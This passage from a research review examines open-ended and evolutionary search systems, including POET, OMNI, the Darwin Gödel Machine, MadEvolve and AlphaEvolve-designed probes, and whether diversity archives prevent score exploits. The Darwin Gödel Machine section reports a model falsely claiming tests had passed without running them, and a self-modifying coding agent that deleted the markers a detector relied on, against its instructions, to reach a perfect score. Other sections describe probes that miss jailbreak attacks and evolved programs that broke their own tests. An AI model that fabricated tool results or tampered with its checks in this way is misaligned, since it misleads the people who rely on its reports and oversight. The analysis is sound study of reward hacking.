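The direct runs converged on walkers that moved forward and then froze in front of a difficult obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A walker that freezes earns a few points, but one that crosses the course earns several times as many. Freezing is only a local optimum, like the false peaks in the deceptive mazes, so the result doesn't show that POET would avoid an exploit with the highest score.

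A gradual curriculum is a stronger baseline for POET than training from scratch. The walker began on flat ground and moved through courses that became steadily more like the target. Wang and colleagues sampled 18 targets from three POET runs and ran the curriculum five times on each. They graded each target by how many of three conditions it met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. The standard hard version of this task has values of 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. The curriculum often solved targets that met one condition but fell well short of those that met two or three.

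Two features of the comparison favour POET. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum also had only as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target. POET was training up to 20 walkers at once, so the total computation it needed to solve one course includes the training on the others. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

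### What transfer contributes

Removing transfer tests the role of stepping stones more directly. POET solved courses that met all three conditions in the three ordinary runs, but solved none in three runs without transfer. In each ordinary run, POET tried almost 19,000 times to transfer a better walker to an existing course, and succeeded about half the time.

One transfer in POET shows how training on a harder task can improve performance on an easier one. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it tripped until it learned to stand up. The upright walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course and eventually scored 349. In a separate run without transfer, the crouching walker barely changed its gait over 3,000 iterations and reached only 309.

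The version without transfer still ranked courses by novelty, so the experiment shows the value of exchanging walkers but does not test the value of seeking novel courses. POET's novelty score compares the numbers that describe the courses rather than the skills a walker needs to complete them, so two courses can count as different even if the same gait solves both.

The original POET could eventually run out of new challenges because its obstacles had maximum sizes and the walker's body was fixed. The follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original demonstration still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

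Later work applied a similar idea to opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which trains an agent for two-player games against a population of stored opponents. Each opponent has its own collection of environments in which the agent does much worse than it could. Storing environments with opponents matters because the hardest environment on average and the hardest opponent on average may not form the hardest pair.

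### Asking a language model what is interesting

A system that can describe almost any task can produce trivial variations forever. A household robot could keep learning to arrange the same cutlery in slightly different ways, and a simple novelty measure would count each arrangement as new. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, which roughly means new and worth learning.

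OMNI first measures learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task:

learning progress = |recent success rate − slower-moving average of that rate|

The actual calculation also adjusts both rates to give more weight to changes on tasks the agent rarely completes. The agent practises tasks with high learning progress more often, because they are neither mastered nor hopeless. OMNI then gives the language model a description of what the agent can already do, and the model labels the other tasks interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of boring tasks by 0.001. If one interesting task and nine boring ones show equal progress, the interesting task's share of practice rises from 10% to about 99%.

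Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter (a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft), BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions), and AI2-THOR (a simulated kitchen). The figures are medians over ten runs. They counted a task as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI and 60% in AI2-THOR.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter: interesting tasks learned | Crafter: all tasks learned | BabyAI: tasks learned | Kitchen: tasks learned |
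|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and interestingness (OMNI) | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The Crafter test had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting more logs, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. OMNI learned more tasks overall even though it rarely practised the boring ones, which suggests that its skills carried over to them.

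The kitchen result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on tasks that it had sampled. OMNI used GPT-4 to propose tasks that were both interesting and learnable, while the other methods drew random sequences of up to ten conditions. OMNI's lead may therefore be due as much to easier tasks as to more interesting ones.

### Interestingness as a proxy

The language model's judgement is a proxy for what people find worthwhile. To check it, Zhang and colleagues built an oracle that labelled tasks using their own definition of interesting. In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI performed almost as well with the language model as with the oracle. It also did better than learning progress alone when the boring tasks in Crafter were combinations or rewordings of interesting tasks.

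These tests show that the model can recognise several kinds of repetition. They provide much less evidence about what people would find interesting, because the researchers chose in advance which tasks counted as boring and included examples of the choices they wanted in the prompt. In Crafter and BabyAI, the model also judged a fixed list of tasks, so the experiments did not test whether a search would lead to tasks that the model overrated.

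Zhang and colleagues warn that if developers trained a task generator to produce tasks the language model rates as interesting, those ratings might become unreliable. They propose correcting the model with human feedback as training continues. Replacing a novelty formula with a language model therefore removes some obvious faults, but a search could still exploit the model's ratings.

### OMNI-EPIC: tasks written as code

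Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let the language model write new environments for a simulated robot as well as judge them:

1. Pick a stored task at random and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including any that earlier agents failed.
2. Ask a language model to propose a new task that is interesting and learnable.
3. Ask a language model to write the simulated world, the reward and a separate check for success.
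4. Compare the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and discard it if a language model finds it uninteresting.
5. Train an agent on it, starting from the agent that solved the most similar task.
6. Store the task if the agent passes the check. If not, revise the task and try again, and store it as a failure if the attempts run out.

In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent that had learned on the moving segments then crossed it. The system also used failures. After an agent failed to get through a field of obstacles, it proposed a similar field with fewer of them.

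Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with one version that had no archive and another that didn't ask for interesting tasks. They first placed each task on a grid according to an embedding of its description and code, and reported that the full system filled significantly more cells. These runs skipped training and assumed that an agent could solve every task, so they measured the variety of proposed tasks, not of learned skills. They ran each version only three times, which is too few for the exact form of their statistical test to give a p-value below 0.05, so their claim of significance at that level is weaker than it looks.

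The second comparison included training, with five runs of each version. The measure was the number of tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that an agent eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The full system again had the highest count, which kept rising throughout the runs. This is evidence against early stagnation, but it is partly circular, because a system that selects tasks a language model rates as interesting will naturally do well on a count limited to such tasks.

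The check for success is also imperfect. In a study, 50 participants agreed with it 72.7% of the time, so some tasks archived as solved probably weren't. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is harder to exploit than the reward because agents don't train on it. But the system keeps revising a failed task until an agent passes or the attempts run out, which may favour tasks whose checks are too lenient.

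### Coding agents that modify themselves

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agents can change the code but not the model:

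1. Draw a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's odds and having many working offspring lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. Have the parent analyse logs of its own performance, propose a new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming problems, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
4. Store it if it can still edit code, however low it scores.

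The archive preserves variety without cells or descriptors by keeping every working agent. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the share rose from 14% to 38%. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

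Zhang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modify the latest working agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because a bad change to the latest agent affected every later one. Always modifying the best agent so far (second row) recovers about 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench and 16 of the 24 lost on Polyglot. The remaining 8 to 10 points are a better estimate than the full loss of what the search gains from also building on weaker agents.

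The history of the best SWE-bench agent fits this explanation, since two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents. The evidence is fairly thin, though. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report only one figure for each altered version. The Polyglot set had only 50 problems, so the gap between 38% and 30% is four problems.

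The reported gains are also partly luck, because the search picks the highest of many scores. The best agent solved 30.7% of the problems on the full Polyglot benchmark, down from 38% on a subset, while the original agent's score hardly changed (14.2%).

The evolved agents also outperformed the original on problems that the search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the original agent's share, and the one evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with the original's 20%. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come mainly from tricks specific to one benchmark. But both benchmarks score programs by running tests, so the results don't rule out a trick that works on such tests in general. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot agent and the original with either of two other language models, the Polyglot agent scored only 1.2 to 1.3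 points higher.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two newer systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a whole clade, which is an agent and its descendants. This resembles Kistemaker and Whiteson's idea of prospects, because an agent with a modest score may still have excellent descendants. However, if the measure relies on the descendants' benchmark scores, an exploit they inherit will also raise it. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a software problem.

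### An agent that defeated the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model behind their agents. During long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its results without running the tool. For example, it might report that a program had passed all its tests when it had run none.

The agent's code attached special markers to each real use of a tool, so if the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool instead of using one. On each problem, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and, if it avoided them completely, up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model.

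The search ran for 150 iterations and kept its archive. One agent scored 1.67 out of a maximum of 2.0 by improving its records of tool use and removing imaginary results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers the detector looked for, although the model could still imagine its results. The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers, and the detector's code was hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues report that such exploits were more frequent when the agents could see that code.

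The archive preserved both the exploit and the better solution, but a user who picked the highest score would have chosen the exploit. Zhang and colleagues discovered the exploit by examining the changes to the code, which are easier to trace because the archive records each agent's ancestry. They report no run of this experiment without an archive, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping more agents made the exploit more or less likely.

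The system's other comparisons can't settle that question either, because they rank versions by score. Scores can show that a search has stagnated, but a successful exploit looks like progress. A version that found only the honest agent would have scored 1.67 here and looked worse than one that found the exploit. A fairer test would be to run the system with and without its archive on the same faulty detector, then have people read the winning agents' code.

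## Reports of exploits in evolutionary and program-search runs

Researchers often find exploits while working on something else, as when one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents deleted the markers that a detector relied on. The runs they report weren't designed to test diversity, and few reports include a matching run without an archive. People also tend to write up the most striking cases, so the reports can't show how often exploits occur or whether an archive makes them rarer. But a single exploit in a run with an archive is enough to show that an archive alone doesn't always prevent them.

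### Faults in simulators and scores

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who run evolution in software. They asked for stories on mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

In one of the best-known reports, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks in 1994. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and moved fast by falling over. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

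Fixing one loophole can also open another. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well, but when he watched them he saw long poles with heavy tops. They kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

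Nick Cheney and colleagues found a fault in their simulator. To save computation, their program simulated small soft robots in coarser time steps than large ones. The search produced robots of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate across the floor. Cheney's group increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the program chose its time steps.

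Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the algorithms in these three cases preserved diversity, so the cases show what a search can exploit but not whether an archive would have helped. They also report that a group at the University of Freiburg trained an agent to play the Atari game Q\*bert using a simple evolution strategy, which has no mechanism for preserving different kinds of solution. The agent found a way of finishing the first level after which the game failed to move on and kept awarding points. This bug, which even developers of the original game hadn't known about, let the agent raise the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million.

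Two other anecdotes come from MAP-Elites. In one, the search was building the archive of gaits for the six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues later damaged. One cell required a gait in which no foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed it would stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In the other, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how well the arm could move a box without grasping it. The search found ways to strike the box that forced the gripper open.

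Neither of these is clearly an exploit of the score, since the robot did walk and the arm did move the box. But they show one way an archive can make strange solutions more likely. MAP-Elites searches for a solution for every cell, including cells that no ordinary solution can fill, and exploiting a fault in the simulator may be the easiest way to fill some of them. In Mouret and Clune's soft-robot experiment, MAP-Elites kept robots whose speed came from a quirk of the simulator.

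### Programs that broke their own tests

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that passed the tests by always returning an empty list, which has no elements out of order.

In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to it and every other program in its population. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the winning programs, which were plainly still broken.

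Separating the candidates into cells or islands would not have helped, because they all shared the same evaluator. Once the files were gone, every program had a perfect score, so selection could not favour one over another. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually solved the problem in all the GenProg cases they describe.

### How a language model searches for programs

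Newer systems replace GenProg's random edits with a language model that rewrites code. The best known is Google's AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve is an open-source version, and Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, built a similar system for problems in cosmology. Theirs works as follows:

1. Pick a parent program from one of five islands, usually one with a high score.
2. Retrieve a few other programs as inspirations, including the best so far and some with a different structure.
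3. Show them all to a language model and ask for a better program. By default the model edits part of the parent about 70% of the time and writes a complete replacement about 30% of the time.
4. Tune the new program's numerical settings automatically, so that a good idea doesn't fail because of a badly chosen number.
5. Run the program and let the evaluator score it.
6. Add it to its island, offer it to a MAP-Elites grid, and put it in a separate list of top scorers if it ranks high enough.
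7. Every few generations, copy the best tenth of each island to the next island in a ring.

The grid's three dimensions are code length, how much the program differs from a set of reference programs, and the score. The first two describe how a program is written, which may have little to do with whether it exploits the evaluator.

When the score is one of the dimensions, an exploit that scores far above an honest program lands in a different cell and can't replace it, just as H survived when E had its own cell. An exploit that scores only slightly higher may fall in the same score range, and if the two programs also match on the other dimensions, it replaces the honest one.

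### An average that hid the important scales

One of MadEvolve's tasks was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from its distribution today. Cosmologists want this reconstruction because sound waves left faint ripples in the early distribution, and the size of those ripples can be used to measure distances. Gravity has since blurred the ripples. Li and colleagues first scored each program by how well its reconstruction correlated with the true early distribution, averaged equally over all scales.

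Most of the information cosmologists need is at large scales, but the average gave those scales no extra weight. Suppose the score averages 50 scales, of which 5 are large. A sound program has a correlation of 0.95 at the large scales and 0.60 at the small ones, for an average of 0.635. Another program scores higher, at 0.644, because its correlation of 0.66 at the small scales more than offsets its drop to 0.50 at the large ones.

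The search produced programs of this kind, which Li and colleagues called scientifically useless. They then penalized any program whose correlation at large scales fell below a set minimum, and report that this stopped the problem.

More test data would not have exposed this exploit. Li and colleagues scored candidates on a single simulated universe and found no sign of overfitting in a final test on others they had held out. Testing on held-out simulations is a good way to check whether a program has adapted to only one simulation, but like re-testing, it doesn't reveal a systematic fault in the score.

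The researchers who reported the exploit don't say what else the archive held. The gains from the exploit were small, so the score dimension may not have separated the useless programs from sound ones. Each run starts from a human-designed algorithm, so the researchers always had at least one program that didn't use the exploit.

The score also didn't measure simplicity, which the researchers wanted so that they could understand the results. When the prompt set no limit, the language models kept adding adjustable parameters. On a task to recover information from contaminated radio maps, a program from generation 52 scored 0.97 with nine parameters. Later versions with 30 to 60 parameters improved on it by less than 0.4%. MadEvolve records the ancestry of its best program and the changes made at each step, so a user can go back to a simpler ancestor. Here that record may be more useful than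 the variety in the grid.

### A policy that discarded nothing

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models need for long prompts. As a model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. An eviction policy decides which tokens' numbers to discard, and a good one discards most of them with little loss of accuracy.

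Each candidate policy ranked the tokens and returned a list of those to keep. The evaluator measured how accurately the model answered questions about long prompts. In one run, a mutation removed the short piece of code that cut the list to the permitted length. The policy then kept every token and scored high because it compressed nothing.

Poudel and colleagues repaired the evaluator by checking each policy's list of tokens before scoring it. A policy that picks individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number, all from the prompt and without repeats. Any other list is invalid, however accurate the model is. Policies that keep whole blocks don't have to match the number exactly. The code that selects the blocks determines how many tokens remain, which is a weaker guarantee if mutations can change that code.

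The exploit came from a small change to a working program, so the search must have had at least one legitimate policy as a parent. Whether that parent survived would depend on which cell the exploit landed in. To recover it, someone would also have had to notice that the new policy's score was suspiciously high.

The same project's search overfit. In its first four rounds, the evaluator tested policies that discarded only 12% of the cache. The fourth round's policy scored 85.5, the best so far, but it fell about 20 points behind existing methods when it had to discard 25%, and about 40 points behind at 83%. Poudel and colleagues then ran the search with policies that had to discard 83% and gave it a different set of measurements. The resulting policy beat the existing methods they tested whenever it had to discard 75% or more, although it still does poorly at understanding long documents.

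### Better on average, worse on jailbreaks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers started the search from an existing design, the attention probe, and aimed to reduce a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks.

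Kramár and colleagues then tested two of the designs the search found on types of prompt missing from the data used to train the probes and set their thresholds. These included very long prompts and attacks reworded with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

| Probe | Overall test error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Jailbreak attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
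| Attention probe (starting design) | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Early AlphaEvolve design | 2.87% | 7.8% | 42.3% |
| Later AlphaEvolve design | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% |

Both new designs had a lower overall error and were far better on long prompts, but they missed many more jailbreak attacks than the design the search had started from. This isn't clearly an exploit, because the new designs are real improvements on most of the test and part of the difference may come from where each probe's threshold happened to fall. It does show that a lower overall error can hide a large loss on one kind of input.

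The separate test data provided an independent check and let the researchers compare alternatives. They chose a human-designed probe for their further experiments. Its overall error of 2.64% was statistically indistinguishable from the later AlphaEvolve design's, and it missed 2.4% of the jailbreak attacks.

### What the exploits prove about archives

MadEvolve and OpenEvolve, which produced the cache policies, both combine a MAP-Elites grid with islands. Both searches still produced high-scoring exploits. Although these are only two cases, they are enough to reject the claim that an archive alone prevents exploits.

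Archives may still make exploits less common, but reports like these aren't enough to test this. People rarely write about runs in which nothing went wrong, and if they miss an exploit, they report the run as a success.

Sims, Cheney's group, Li and colleagues, and Poudel and colleagues all fixed their problems by changing the simulator or the score. None of them reports doing so by adding cells or islands or by changing the descriptor. Nobody seems to have tried that, so this is weak evidence that it would fail. But the repairs do suggest that people who find a specific fault usually have a more direct way to fix it.

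### Islands that converged anyway

Li and colleagues also report premature convergence. In several early runs, all the islands ended up with nearly identical programs, and further search brought little improvement. They say that the grid and the islands together preserved several different strategies in their final runs.

Migration may have been too fast for MadEvolve's islands to develop separately. By default, MadEvolve copies programs between its five islands every five generations, and each generation produces only one new program. If the migration interval counts generations the same way, a leading program can reach every island after about 20 new programs, or four per island. That is a small part of MadEvolve's four main runs, which lasted between 233 and 1,165 generations.

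To prevent this, Li and colleagues adjusted how many programs migrated and how often, how the system chose between language models, and how often it asked for complete rewrites. They found that trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were long enough to reveal the problem. They also found that when they asked only for improvements, the models made small refinements that rarely escaped local optima, while asking for radically new approaches led to new kinds of solution sooner.

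Even a run that keeps improving can end on a lower peak. For the early-universe task, Li and colleagues ran the search twice from different starting algorithms. The first run started from the standard method, which scored 0.752, and reached 0.924 after more than 1,100 generations. The second started from a stronger human-designed method, which scored 0.933, and reached 0.959. The first run therefore never reached the second run's starting score, although the stronger method was well known and the language models' training data probably described it.

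Poudel and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their cache policies. Their first three rounds scored 76.9, 83.0 and 83.6, and they concluded that more searching would not help because the programs were using the wrong measurements. After they redesigned the task, their new starting policy scored about 91.2 before any evolution, and the search added only about 0.2.

### Archive components at equal budget

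None of these projects compared its system with a simpler search that had no archive. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, did so on a large scale. A harness is the part of a program-search system that decides which stored programs the language model should rewrite. They began with a greedy harness that always rewrites the best program so far, and added OpenEvolve's features in stages:

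1. Draw the parent from the 10, 20 or 30 best programs.
2. Sometimes draw it from all the programs found so far, whatever their scores.
3. Write fewer versions of each parent, and use the savings to take more steps.
4. Show the model inspirations from a MAP-Elites grid.
5. Run several islands with migration.

Adding another family of methods, based on tree search, brought the total to 30 harnesses. Gupta and colleagues tested them with four language models on three mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. For a given model and problem, every run produced the same number of programs, from 160 for the largest model to 1,600 for the two smallest. These budgets are similar to those of MadEvolve's runs.

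Each harness had five runs per combination. Gupta and colleagues compared its best result with the best of five greedy runs, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 30 or 100, and calculated how often the harness won on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. The complete OpenEvolve design did worst, at 3.3%. The best harness, at 91.4%, was almost as simple as the greedy method. It rewrote the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one 20% of the time.

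That lead was not statistically significant once Gupta and colleagues corrected for testing so many harnesses, which raised the p-value from 0.023 to 0.678. OpenEvolve's poor result could also be due to chance, since one or two of the 30 harnesses would probably do about this badly even if none really differed from the greedy method. The safest conclusion is that OpenEvolve's extra machinery showed no general benefit on these problems, though it seemed to help in one of the 12 combinations.

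The greedy method sometimes got stuck. On one problem, 30 greedy runs with the same model and starting program split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. But at least 14 of the 30 reached the high-scoring group, so the chance that five runs would all miss it is at most about 4%. Taking the best of five runs gives every harness the benefit of restarts, which may be all the variety these problems require.

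The comparison also tests only one use of MAP-Elites. In OpenEvolve, the grid supplies examples for the language model, while the parents come mainly from the highest scorers. Gupta and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well standard MAP-Elites, which selects parents from the grid, would do. They also provide no evidence about exploits, because the score on these problems is very close to the real goal.

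Variety among the harnesses themselves was more useful. Gupta and colleagues used their stored runs to estimate the average score from different ways of spending the same budget:

| How the budget was spent | Average score |
|---|---|
| One harness chosen at random, run five times | 82.5% |
| Greedy harness, run five times | 84.4% |
| Five different harnesses, run once each | 84.5% |
| Twelve runs started, then cut to five, two and one | 85.8% |

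Trying five harnesses protects a user who doesn't know which one suits the problem, but it did no better than repeating the greedy method. The gain came from starting many runs and stopping the weaker ones early. This works only if early scores predict final ones, and here they did so fairly well by the halfway point, partly because a run's best score can never fall. On a deceptive problem, early stopping could end the run that would eventually have scored highest.
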